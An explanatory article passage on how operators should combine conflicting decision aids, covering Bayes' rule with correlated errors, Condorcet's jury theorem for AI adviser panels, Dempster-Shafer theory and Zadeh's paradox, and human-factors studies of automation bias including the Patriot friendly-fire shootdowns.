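If stopping the concert causes half the loss it prevents, the operator should stop it at 72% but not at 30%. Yet neither aid has become less accurate, and testing each one separately would have revealed no problem.

A warning from the predictor alone, however, becomes stronger evidence of danger, because many of the predictor's false alarms now coincide with one from the detector. The cases where only the predictor warns include 54 real dangers and 196 false alarms, so the probability of danger is 21.6%, up from 10.9%. When the detector alone warns, the probability rises only from 1.5% to 2.0%.

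The detector may also miss every danger that the predictor misses. In that case, the risk when neither tool warns is 0.24%, more than three times the earlier figure. Any alert from the detector alone would then be false, because every real danger it detected would also have triggered the predictor.

One remedy is to consider the shared cause separately. In *Probability judgement* (2016), the statistician Glenn Shafer gives the example of two witnesses who each say they heard a burglar enter his house. Both could have mistaken a dog for a burglar, so he can't treat their reports as independent until he has considered separately whether a dog was there. Similarly, a control room operator would check the camera image for a busker before counting the second alert as confirmation.

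### What would more advisers add?

A control room with several aids could follow the majority. The classic argument for doing so is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which applies to yes-or-no questions with a correct answer. If the advisers are independent and each is right more than half the time, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of advisers grows.

With advisers who are each right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78.4% of the time:

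0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

If independent advisers are each right 70% of the time and decide by majority vote, with a coin toss to break ties, 14 of them will reach the right answer 93.8% of the time. Two will reach it only 70% of the time, the same as one adviser alone, because both are right in 49% of cases and they disagree in another 42%, where the coin picks the right answer half the time. Condorcet's jury theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer two equally good aids to one. An operator can do better with two aids by using Bayes' rule, which takes into account which aid warned and how good each one is.

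The condition that advisers are right more than half the time can also mislead when danger is rare. At a base rate of 2%, an aid that never warns is right in 98% of intervals, so the relevant measure is how often the aids are right when danger is present. If three independent detectors each catch 40% of dangers, a majority vote will catch only 35%, and a control room that follows the vote will miss more dangers than one that relies on a single detector.

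Recent work looks at the theorem from the position of someone who sees the votes but not the correct answer. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often a panel will look divided, meaning that at least two advisers are on each side. If there are K advisers, each right with probability p and wrong with probability q = 1 − p, the probability of a visible split is

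1 − q^(K−1) × (Kp + q) − p^(K−1) × (Kq + p).

The two subtracted terms cover the cases where at most one adviser is right or at most one is wrong. Both shrink to zero as K grows, so a split becomes almost certain even as the majority becomes more reliable. With 20 advisers who are each 90% accurate, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet the user sees a split in about 61% of cases.

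Below an accuracy of 80%, a split becomes more likely than a correct majority once the panel is large enough. This first happens with 6 advisers at 60% accuracy, 14 at 70% and 32 at 75%. If each of K advisers is right with probability p and wrong with probability q, the chance of no split falls roughly like p^K as K grows, and the chance of a wrong majority falls roughly like (4pq)^(K/2). These rates are equal when p² = 4pq, or p = 4q, which gives the 80% limit. At or above that accuracy, a correct majority is more likely than a split, however large the panel.

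An operator has reason not to treat every disagreement as a malfunction, but the size of the majority still matters. With 14 advisers at 70% accuracy, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall but only 84.5% of the time after an 8–6 vote. The odds that the majority is right are the odds that a single adviser is right, raised to the power of the winning margin. For an 8–6 vote, that is (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1. When two equally accurate advisers disagree, the margin is zero, so the odds are even.

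These results assume that advisers err independently, which real AI advisers rarely do. Sasahara and colleagues cite an audit in which nine frontier AI models acting as judges provided only about as much information as two independent judges would. In their simulations, 14 independent advisers, each 70% accurate, are all wrong about once in 20 million questions. With moderate correlation this happens about once in 2,000, and with stronger correlation about once in 66. The user sees a unanimous panel in all three cases, and people often treat correlated signals as independent.

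Correlated errors also usually make the tools disagree less often, so unusually frequent agreement can be a warning sign. Easy questions also produce frequent agreement, so it does not prove that the tools share errors.

Voting also ignores how much harm each kind of error would do. If nine aids detect no danger and one warns of a crush, the majority may well be right, but the operator may still have good reason to act. Sasahara and colleagues recommend keeping a minority answer visible if it points to a serious risk, even when the system displays a single combined answer.

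### Dempster-Shafer theory and the two doctors

Bayes' rule needs a base rate and error rates. Dempster-Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster began in the 1960s and Shafer developed in a 1976 book, can combine evidence when some of these are missing. For each source, the theory divides one unit of belief, called mass, among the possibilities. It can leave some of the mass uncommitted, which means the evidence doesn't favour any of them.

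Shafer explains the idea with Betty and Sally again. He considers Betty 90% reliable, and she tells him that a tree limb fell on his car. Her statement gives him a 0.9 degree of belief that it did. The other 0.1 stays uncommitted, because an unreliable witness may still be telling the truth. If Sally is equally reliable and independently reports the same thing, the chance that both are unreliable is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so his belief rises to 0.99.

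If Sally instead says that no limb fell, they can't both be reliable. That rules out a combination which had a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and leaves three others:

- Only Betty is reliable (0.09).
- Only Sally is reliable (0.09).
- Neither is reliable (0.01).

These add up to 0.19, so Shafer divides each by 0.19 to get 9/19 for a fallen limb, 9/19 for no fallen limb and 1/19 uncommitted.

Dempster's rule of combination does this for any number of possibilities. Let m₁ and m₂ be the masses from the two sources. For every set of possibilities X that isn't empty,

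m(X) = [1 / (1 − K)] × Σ m₁(A) × m₂(B), over all pairs A and B whose overlap is exactly X,

and

K = Σ m₁(A) × m₂(B), over all pairs A and B with no overlap.

K measures the conflict between the two reports. It is 0 when they are fully compatible and 1 when they contradict each other completely. When K is 1, the rule gives no answer because it would require dividing by zero. For Betty and Sally's contradictory reports, K is 0.81.

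Suppose that, for the passage, the predictor's silence puts 0.6 on "safe" and leaves 0.4 uncommitted, while the movement alert puts 0.5 on "danger" and leaves 0.5 uncommitted. The conflict K is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Dividing the remaining masses by 1 − K, or 0.70, gives 43% for safe, 29% for danger and 29% uncommitted. In the theory's terms, danger has a belief of 29% and a plausibility of 57%, which is the belief plus everything uncommitted.

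The 29% figure leaves out the base rate, so an operator who reads it as the probability of a crush would be badly misled. Adding the base rate as a third source, with 0.02 on danger and 0.98 on safe, lowers the belief in danger to 1.6%.

The theory does keep conflict separate from ignorance, so an operator could tell two aids that have very little evidence from two that directly contradict each other. A single probability hides this difference. Couch and Miller (2025), in *Ethical Human-AI Agent Interface Considerations*, propose a display for pilots that uses a related method to show belief, disbelief and ignorance about whether an aircraft is an enemy. The pilot can see when sensors conflict, and then decides which to rely on or looks for more information. Their slides present a design but no test results.

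The best-known objection to Dempster's rule comes from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. In the version in *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, by Dezert, Tchamova and Han, two doctors examine a patient who has meningitis, concussion or a brain tumour. Both doctors put 0.1 on a tumour, but one puts 0.9 on meningitis and the other puts 0.9 on concussion.

Each doctor gives zero to the other's preferred diagnosis, so a tumour is the only diagnosis both consider possible. Multiplying their values for it gives 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and K is 0.99. Dividing 0.01 by 1 − 0.99 gives 1, so the combined result is that the patient certainly has a tumour, although both doctors considered it unlikely. The result would be the same if each had given a tumour one chance in a thousand.

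When two aids can choose only between "safe" and "danger", Dempster's rule cannot produce a third diagnosis, but a zero can still distort the result in a similar way. If the density predictor puts all its mass on "safe", and therefore zero on "danger", combining it with a movement alert that puts 0.9 on "danger" gives complete certainty that the passage is safe.

Several replies handle the conflicting mass differently. *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule* compares some of them, and Dezert and colleagues give the result for another, PCR6.

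| Rule | Result for the two doctors |
|---|---|
| Dempster | Tumour 100% |
| Smets | Tumour 1%, and 99% left on "none of these" |
| Yager | Tumour 1%, and 99% undecided among all three |
| Dubois and Prade | Tumour 1%, meningitis or concussion 81%, meningitis or tumour 9%, concussion or tumour 9% |
| PCR6 | Meningitis 48.6%, concussion 48.6%, tumour 2.8% |

The Smets result makes sense if the list of diagnoses may be incomplete. Yager's result is cautious but doesn't help anyone choose a treatment. Dubois and Prade's is probably closest to what a sensible colleague would conclude from the two reports.

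Rolf Haenni gave a different reply in 2005, according to *Zadeh Example*, a worked demonstration for the statistical software R. He argued that the absurd result came more from how Zadeh modelled the situation than from the rule. A doctor who gives concussion a probability of exactly zero has ruled it out, and few doctors would mean that. The demonstration has each doctor choose from a shorter list and assumes that at least one doctor is right. Each doctor gives 0.99 to a favoured diagnosis and 0.01 to a tumour, and the final probabilities are 49.5% each for meningitis and concussion and 1% for a tumour.

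Replacing the zeros with small probabilities changes the result a lot, even without a new model. If each doctor moves 0.01 of probability from their favourite diagnosis to the one they had ruled out, Dempster's rule gives a tumour 36% and the other two diagnoses 32% each. That result is no longer absurd, but the diagnosis that both doctors thought unlikely still ranks first.

*DSmT*, a paper that promotes a rival theory, objects that Haenni solved a modified example and left the original unsolved. His approach also wouldn't help much at the crowd desk. If the operator assumes only that at least one of two contradictory aids is right, they can conclude only that the crowd is either safe or in danger, which they already knew.

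Another proposal is to check K first and distrust the result when it is high. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* calls this trivially true but objects that no theory defines in advance how much conflict is too much. A low K does not guarantee a reliable result either. Dezert and colleagues construct a case in which the second doctor's report has no effect on the result, whether the conflict is high or low.

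In *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, Zadeh and Ralescu (2013) go further and allow two sources to be combined only if their masses can be matched up so that no two matched masses contradict each other. The two doctors fail this test, so applying it would have prevented the absurd answer. But Betty and Sally also fail it when they disagree, and so do the two aids in the passage, since 0.6 on "safe" and 0.5 on "danger" add up to more than 1. A rule this strict would leave an operator without an answer in many ordinary conflicts.

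Dezert and colleagues also designed a circuit with three lamps to represent the diagnoses. When they simulated it in software with both sources switched on, the currents divided 45%, 45% and 10%, and they concluded that nature contradicts Dempster's rule. This is weak evidence about how to combine two doctors' opinions, because a circuit that adds two currents will produce an average.

In his retrospective, *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, Shafer defends his treatment of independence. He recalls that Dempster's rule requires "entirely distinct bodies of evidence". Critics complained that he offered only intuition for deciding when evidence meets this condition. He answers that Bayesian reasoning depends on the same kind of judgement, since the formula doesn't determine whether it should be applied. He seems to be right about the control room, because the busker causes trouble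 whichever method the operator uses.

### Why the numbers are usually missing

Error rates can be hard to obtain even for aircraft engines, where the industry collects a great deal of data. *Interpretable Aircraft Engine Diagnostic via Expert Indicator Aggregation* (Rabenoro, Lacaille and colleagues, 2015) describes operators who must reach an overall diagnosis from the results of many monitoring algorithms, which each cover part of the engine and can conflict. One common engine type had about one in-flight shutdown per 500,000 flight hours in 2013. Because real faults are so rare, operators see a rather high level of false alarms.

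Their solution includes a naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies error rates as in the concert example and makes the same independence assumption. An operator can look up how often each indicator fires with and without a fault. But early signs of real faults are scarce, and scheduled maintenance tends to remove them before anyone records them, so Rabenoro and colleagues had to test the method on simulated data.

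Crowd control has a similar problem. If the operator closes the gate after an alert and nothing happens, nobody can be sure whether the alert was false or closing the gate worked, and the operator can't safely leave the gate open to find out.

False alarms are easier to measure because uneventful intervals are plentiful. Over 20 quiet six-hour evenings, independent errors would produce about four joint false alarms, while the busker scenario would produce about 22. A control room that logged both aids' alerts together could notice that difference within a season.

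Hit rates take much longer to estimate. Even at the generous base rate of 2%, a control room would need about 28 six-hour events to collect 20 dangerous intervals, assuming staff found every one that the aids missed. If the predictor caught 18 of the 20, its true hit rate could plausibly be between about 70% and 97%. With the other figures unchanged, the risk when only the detector alerts could then be anywhere from 0.4% to 4.3%, so an operator with a limit of 1% could not tell whether to act.

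The joint rates are even harder to estimate. In the example, only 14 of the 10,000 intervals combine real danger with a movement alert and no alert from the other aid, and collecting 10,000 intervals would take about 278 events. A software update to either aid could change its error rates, and the count would have to start again.

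## What did Cummings find about operators and contradictory information?

Few control rooms will have the error rates that Bayes' rule needs, so operators mostly rely on habit. The best-studied habit is automation bias, or accepting a computer's answer too readily. Mary "Missy" Cummings has studied it mainly in military settings. According to Carnegie Council (2021), she is a former US Navy pilot who by 2021 was directing the Humans and Autonomy Lab at Duke University. She later moved to George Mason University.

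### Choosing a missile on paper

In 2004 Cummings published *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems*, a paper about computers that help people make urgent decisions. It describes her experiment on redirecting Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. When an urgent target appears, the operator has to choose which missile to divert from its original target.

Participants worked with paper prototypes (printed mock-ups of a screen). One version ranked the available missiles and so recommended the top one. The other only filtered the list and left the choice to the participant. Half of the participants who saw a ranking also had information that made the recommended missile the wrong choice.

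People with the ranking decided faster. But when the recommendation was wrong, they tended to accept it anyway, and their accuracy fell. Cummings dropped the ranking from the later prototype because of this bias.

The experiment shows that people can follow a recommendation despite contrary information, but it doesn't show how much harm this would do in real use. A real aid might be wrong once in fifty decisions, and the time saved on the other 49 could matter more than the one error. Filtering also carries a risk, because if the filter wrongly removes the best missile, the operator can't choose it and may never know it was available.

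In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan describe a similar problem with two displays for assigning missiles to missions. Military users generally agreed that the detailed, lightly filtered display gave them too much work. But they felt that the graphical one, which used a search algorithm to narrow the options, didn't show enough for them to understand the problem fully.

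### Missed events and wrong instructions

Cummings built on research by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who divided automation bias into two kinds of error. Operators make an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid did not detect it. They make a commission error when they follow an aid's instruction without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it.

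In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and pressed buttons when certain events occurred. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

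| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled properly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | No instructions |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The middle rows are the evidence for automation bias, but the last row shows that students with the aid did better overall. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about 6 fewer on the other 12. If those rates stayed the same, the aid would stop being useful once it failed on about a fifth of events. That calculation counts every event equally, but a control room would treat a missed crush as more serious than a missed button press.

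The students followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though they underestimated its reliability. The aid announced 94% of events and gave correct instructions 94% of the time, but the students' average estimates for both were about 82%.

Skitka's two possible explanations were that people see the contradictory information and discount it, or that they never look at it. To distinguish between them, she gave 70 other students a written scenario in which a pilot hears a bang and smells smoke. The computer indicates that engine 1 is on fire, but the gauges indicate that engine 2 is failing. The students read how reliable each source was, then chose which engine to turn off. They usually followed the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer.

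Skitka concluded that the students in the simulator had probably not checked the gauges. The evidence is indirect, because the experiment did not record where they were looking. The conclusion is still fairly encouraging, since it is easier for a designer to make information more visible than to change how people weigh it.

Simple reminders don't seem to be enough, though. In another experiment with the same simulator, 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Having a partner made no difference to how often students followed wrong instructions or missed events, although the partner was also busy with multiplication problems. Neither telling students that they must verify every instruction nor adding the word "Verify" to the screen helped significantly. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced the number of wrong instructions followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but students missed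 just as many events.

### Ice on the wing or the tail

Two other studies that Cummings drew on involved professional pilots and a more realistic danger, icing. Ice on an aircraft's wings or tail can cause a stall. A tail stall requires nearly the opposite recovery actions from a wing stall, so a wrong diagnosis can make the situation worse.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, tested three groups of nine pilots in a simulator. One group had no aid, one had a status display that showed where the ice was, and one had a command display that recommended a response. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, add that the aid was accurate 70% of the time and that each pilot flew 20 approaches, four without ice. The simulator also reproduced the shaking that ice causes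 in the airframe or controls, so pilots could feel evidence that contradicted the display.

Bragg and colleagues report stalls in 30% of cases without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. If those rates applied to all the icing approaches, an aid that was right 70% of the time would lead to stalls in

0.70 × 18% + 0.30 × 89% = 39%

of them, which is worse than having no aid. The aid would have to be right about 83% of the time just to break even. With nine pilots in each group, these figures are only rough.

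Wrong information did more harm when it came as a command or when the type of icing was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder therefore suggest that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues make an exception for problems that need an immediate response, such as a stall, where a command may be worth the risk of an occasional wrong action. A crowd operator with several minutes to check the cameras is probably better off with status information, but one who sees people falling at the gate may need a command.

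An aid's overall accuracy doesn't show whether it is right in a particular case. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested a display that continually updated the system's confidence in its own performance. Two groups of 15 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches. Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls than those who knew only the system's overall reliability, and were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.

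That second result may be more useful for the crowd desk, because an operator who has held the gate based on one aid's advice needs to notice if the passage is getting worse and be willing to reopen the gate.

### Did Patriot operators ignore contradictory information?

Cummings' best-known real-world example is Patriot, the US Army's air defence missile system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq it shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, present the shootdowns as a case of automation bias. Patriot was in its automatic mode, level six on the Sheridan and Verplank scale, in which it fires unless the operator objects. Operators had about 15 seconds to do so. The displays were confusing and often wrong, and operators lacked training. Given the laboratory evidence,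 Cummings and her co-authors were not surprised that nobody vetoed the launches.

The 2007 paper places the war in 2004, although the shootdowns happened in 2003. Cummings and colleagues date the loss of the first aircraft, a British Tornado, to 23 March 2003, but FlightGlobal (2004) gives 22 March. Time zones probably explain the difference, since the shootdown seems to have happened shortly before midnight Greenwich time, when it was already 23 March in Kuwait. Both sources date the loss of the second aircraft, a US Navy F/A-18, to 2 April.

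Official findings support much of Cummings' account. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, reviewed Patriot's performance and, according to SpaceNews, concluded in its summary that the system had too much autonomy and that troops should have played a greater role in choosing targets. In a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had atrophied. Cummings and colleagues quote the Army's description of soldiers as "100% reliant" on the system.

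But an operator makes a commission error only if there was other information to check, and the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had very little. The Royal Air Force inquiry, as summarised in a press report in the AI Incident Database, found that the crew mistook the aircraft for a missile that homes in on radar. The Tornado's identification system, which should have sent a coded signal marking it as friendly, had failed. The crew was inexperienced and had no direct link to its battalion headquarters to ask about friendly aircraft. SpaceNews reports that the Defense Science Board also found that the military could not combine data from Patriot's radar and other sensors on the battlefield.

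The Patriot crew never received the friendly signal that would have contradicted the system's classification. The operator's screen provided little other evidence, since it shows the computers' conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. In the Tornado case, the crew therefore seems to have lacked contradictory evidence rather than ignored it, and had about 15 seconds to find any. Better training might have made the crew more suspicious, but they would still have needed a way to check the classification.

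Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that the Defense Science Board blamed well-known but uncorrected problems with Patriot's identification system. Cummings and colleagues describe another fault, in which Patriot batteries operating close together caused false targets to appear on operators' screens. One automated system was interfering with another, but the operator saw only a single display with a target on it.

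In a third incident, a Patriot radar mistakenly tracked an American F-16. The pilot was warned that a hostile radar was targeting the aircraft and fired at the Patriot battery. Each system misidentified the other, but no operator could compare their outputs because the pilot saw only the cockpit warning and the Patriot crew saw only its own screen.

At a 2024 workshop, Cummings described a case in which people could oversee autonomous vehicles but could not intervene to prevent a crash, according to the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025).

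### When ignoring the computer makes things worse

In Cummings' later experiments, operators sometimes did worse when they disregarded the automation. *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) studied operators who each supervised several different unmanned vehicles. An automated scheduler prompted them, at one of three rates, to consider new plans. When operators ignored the prompts and instead replanned rapidly, they increased their own workload and kept the vehicles from performing at full capacity.

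"Consensus" here means agreement between a person and the automation about when to consider a new plan. People with video game experience tended to cooperate more with the scheduler and get better results, while people with negative attitudes towards unmanned aircraft tended to perform worse. These associations don't prove that cooperation caused the better results. Still, training operators to distrust every recommendation would be a poor way to address automation bias.

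People can also improve a computer's plan. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues had operators guide a team of vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and attacked hostile ones. Human guidance improved performance by up to 50%, although it did not significantly help with tasks that needed fast, precise calculation. For example, the operator could send vehicles to a distant area likely to contain targets, which the software might miss because it planned only a few steps ahead.

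Among these works, that system also comes closest to dealing with conflict between automated systems. Each vehicle has its own planner, and two planners may select the same task. Each planner bids according to how much the task would improve its plan's score. The vehicles exchange bids, and the highest bidder gets the task. As long as the vehicles stay well enough connected, the procedure is guaranteed to end without conflicting assignments.

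The planners can resolve the conflict automatically because they run the same software and score tasks in the same way. A density predictor and an anomaly detector have no common score, so a forecast of 1.8 people per square metre can't be ranked against a velocity five standard deviations from normal. The vehicles are also dividing up work, whereas the crowd aids imply different things about the state of the passage.

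Even a common score depends on someone's priorities. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues point out that scheduling algorithms typically consider only variables that designers chose in advance, with fixed weightings. Their study let operators adjust the scheduler's objectives. With this control, an operator can correct an aid that is optimizing for the wrong goal, rather than having to accept or reject each plan.

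Cummings' 2024 commentary on automation failure raises the possibility that a conflict never reaches the operator. According to Skraaning and Jamieson, whose article prompted the commentary, she notes that regulators have no requirements for machine vision and that in one case an AI vision system "reasoned away" sensor information that did not match its expectations. The software in effect made the same mistake that people make when they show automation bias.

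Machine vision can also detect things that aren't there. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Cummings notes that by May 2022 American regulators had received 758 complaints about "phantom braking", or braking for no apparent reason, in two Tesla models. If a crowd aid misses real evidence or detects false evidence before it calculates a score, the operator may see two displays agree despite the error, or conflict when nothing in the crowd explains it.

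### From one aid to two

Cummings' missile experiment set one recommendation against other information, so it doesn't show which of two aids an operator will follow.

If people follow wrong instructions mainly because they stop looking for other information, operators will tend to follow whichever aid they notice first. A loud movement alarm might lead the operator to hold the gate without checking the density forecast, and so without knowing that the two aids conflict.

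A second aid could also prevent some omission errors. Skitka's students missed events when their only aid gave no alert and nothing else prompted them to look. At the concert, the movement alert provides that prompt. It can't help when neither aid gives an alert, and the absence of alerts on both displays might make an operator even less inclined to watch the cameras.

Two more of Skitka's written scenarios resemble the situation in the passage, because one source indicated that action was needed and the other that nothing was wrong. In one scenario, 61 students played the supervisor of a nuclear plant where a computer and a set of gauges disagreed about whether the reactor was overheating. Their average scores imply that they followed the computer in about 68% of choices when it indicated that a shutdown was needed, and the gauges in about 69% when the gauges did. The students tended to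 follow whichever source indicated a need for action, and whether that source was a computer mattered much less.

The other scenario involved 69 students and a possible engine fault in a car. They again leaned towards the source that called for action, which meant pulling over, but this preference disappeared when the neighbourhood was dangerous. An operator with the same tendency would, quite sensibly, send a steward to check the passage on a lone movement alert but hesitate more before closing the gate on people who might need to get out.

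Skitka calls this tendency an action bias, partly because people sometimes followed the less reliable source. But reliability alone doesn't determine the best choice. Suppose the computer is right 80% of the time and indicates overheating, while the gauges are right 90% of the time and indicate no problem. If their errors are independent and overheating was as likely as not beforehand, the chance of overheating is

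(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 31%.

With a base rate of 2%, it is 0.9%. Either figure could justify a shutdown if the alternative is a radioactive release and shutting down means a few hours without electricity. As with the gate at the concert, the choice depends on how the harm from not acting compares with the harm from acting.

*An Examination of Pilot-Reported Trust and Response to Information Conflicts* reports a similar tendency in a survey of 108 pilots. Most said they had acted on the certified cockpit system instead of an uncertified app, partly because the system indicated the greater hazard. They also trusted the system more, and their training had required them to use it, so the survey can't isolate the effect of the hazard.

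The form of the advice may also matter. In the icing study, wrong commands did more harm than wrong status information, which suggests that operators could follow an aid displaying "Hold the gate" over one displaying "1.8 people per square metre", even if the second were more accurate. This is only a reasonable guess, because Sarter and Schroeder never tested the two kinds of display in conflict with each other.

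The laboratory results may also underestimate experienced operators. In a commentary that Skraaning and Jamieson quote, Shayne Loft says that most experiments, including his own, make automation fail at random a fixed number of times, so participants can learn how often it fails but not when to expect a failure. In aviation and defence, he has seen people learn the conditions in which their equipment is unreliable and predict when they will need to step in. After a season of concerts, an operator might know that the movement detector often raises false alarms when a busker is playing, and give its alerts less weight on those evenings.

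## What do people do when their advisers disagree?

A few researchers have given people two or more advisers that contradict each other, which Cummings did not do in her missile experiment. Each of these experiments reproduces part of the situation in the concert control room, where a trained operator has two machine aids from different suppliers, but none reproduces all of it.

### An alert that the display contradicted

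In *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands During Closely Spaced Parallel Approaches* (1997), Pritchett and Hansman studied why pilots sometimes disregard automatic alerts. They asked 12 people at a desktop simulator to signal when an aircraft approaching a parallel runway began to stray towards them. No airline pilots took part; three participants were flight instructors, six had some flying experience and three had none.

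The simulator could apply two of the alerting rules that Winder and Kuchar later compared. One used a forbidden strip between the approach paths, and the other was MIT's limit on the probability of a collision. The traffic display showed the strip, the MIT rule's boundary or neither. Automatic alerts followed the strip rule or the MIT rule, or were switched off. Each participant completed 36 runs, covering four traffic scenarios for each of the nine combinations of display and alert settings. The display and the alerts used the same rule in some runs and conflicting rules in others.

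Without automatic alerts, people's timing followed whichever rule they could see, and the effect was statistically significant for both rules. When the alerts used the MIT rule, people reacted closest to the alert if the display showed the same rule, and furthest from it if the display showed the strip. This trend would be expected if people follow an alert less closely when the display contradicts it, but reactions varied so much that it was not statistically significant.

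The results for the alerts based on the strip don't fit that explanation, because people reacted significantly closer to those alerts when the display showed either rule, including the contradictory one. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a visible rule affects when people act, but only weak evidence about the effect of contradiction.

Both sources were machines, which makes this one of the closest matches to the control room. But only one raised alerts. The other drew a boundary that people had to compare with the traffic themselves, much as an operator might compare a density reading with a limit.

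In an earlier simulator study described in the same paper, active airline pilots flew parallel approaches with a modified version of TCAS while another aircraft strayed towards them. In 40% of cases (155 of 382), the pilots did not reach the minimum vertical speed the system commanded, and near misses were more common when they didn't. These pilots also turned away from the intruder more often, perhaps because they felt a turn made the climb or descent unnecessary.

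Pilots also complied less often, and had more near misses, when they had a more detailed traffic display. The extra detail may have made them more willing to rely on their own judgement, which was poor in this task. In a follow-up with 19 people and no alerting system, participants reacted when the other aircraft was about 1,350 feet to the side, however fast it was closing in. In 42% of the cases where it was closing fast, they reacted too late for any of the six available manoeuvres to work.

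In a companion paper, *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands* (1997), Pritchett and Hansman suggest that pilots feel a need to check because some alerting systems are designed to detect events so rare that pilots hardly ever see them work. False alarms, meanwhile, are common enough to erode trust. A crush detector would have the same problem. Pritchett and Hansman add that pilots who obey a command may have checked it first, so the 40% figure could understate how often pilots check the system's commands.

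### A human adviser against a machine

Two other experiments put a human and an automated adviser in direct conflict. In *Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids* (Pearson, Welk and colleagues, 2016), 126 undergraduates had to choose the safest of three routes for a military convoy. A map implicitly recommended the route with the fewest past bomb sites and the least enemy territory nearby. In a 30-second video, an intelligence officer recommended a different route.

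Slightly more students followed the officer, but the difference was not significant. Students who thought the situation riskier trusted the officer more (a standardised effect of 0.20), and those who reported a higher workload trusted the map less (−0.23). These correlations are modest, and the students rated risk and workload only after choosing. Lyons and Stokes had found the opposite for risk in an earlier study of 40 people, who relied more on the automation when the researchers raised the risk.

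The more useful result for a control room is that the students' choices showed no clear preference, because asking operators which aid they trust more may not reveal which one they will follow. But each student made only one decision, and Pearson and colleagues concede that the map was not true automation, since it did not take over the task.

Merritt, Sinha and colleagues (2015), in *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, gave people a longer task, screening X-ray images, with simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Many participants disregarded both. Among those who relied on advice, people who liked the automation better than the human relied on the automation more during the first half of the task. In the second half, neither liking nor trust predicted whose advice they took.

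An operator who works with the same two aids all season is more like a participant in the second half, so first impressions may matter less than they would in a short trial. The X-ray study also shows that people with conflicting advisers can ignore both and decide for themselves.

### How well do people combine two opinions?

You can lose accuracy by deciding for yourself when your adviser is better than you are. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, measured this loss in three experiments with 40, 37 and 36 participants. People looked at speckled images and judged whether blue or orange dominated. In some blocks they first saw the verdict of an aid that was right 93% of the time. They knew that figure, and they learned after every image whether their answer was correct.

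The researchers measured performance as sensitivity, written d′, which is 0 for guessing and about 5 for near-perfect discrimination. If a person and an aid make independent errors, and the person weights the two opinions in the best possible way, their joint sensitivity is

d′ideal = √(d′person² + d′aid²).

The aid's sensitivity was 3. Across the three experiments, its advice raised people's sensitivity by 0.54 on average, but they still fell 1.00 short of the ideal. Bartlett and McCarley also compared people's performance with that of simpler rules for settling a disagreement with the aid.

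| Rule | People's sensitivity compared with the rule |
|---|---|
| Weight both opinions ideally | 1.00 lower |
| Always follow whichever is better, person or aid | 0.29 lower |
| Follow the aid in 93% of disagreements | 0.11 lower |
| Toss a coin | 0.27 higher |

The hit and false alarm rates imply that people were right about 84% of the time alone and 90% with the aid. They would have been right 93% of the time if they had copied the aid without looking at the images, and about 97% if they had ideally weighted its advice and their own judgment.

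In two of the experiments, the aid also gave a number showing how strong its evidence was. People could simply have deferred to the aid when the number was high and overruled it when the number was low. They did no better with the number than without it, so they seem to have ignored it. Showing an operator each aid's confidence may therefore not be enough to settle a conflict.

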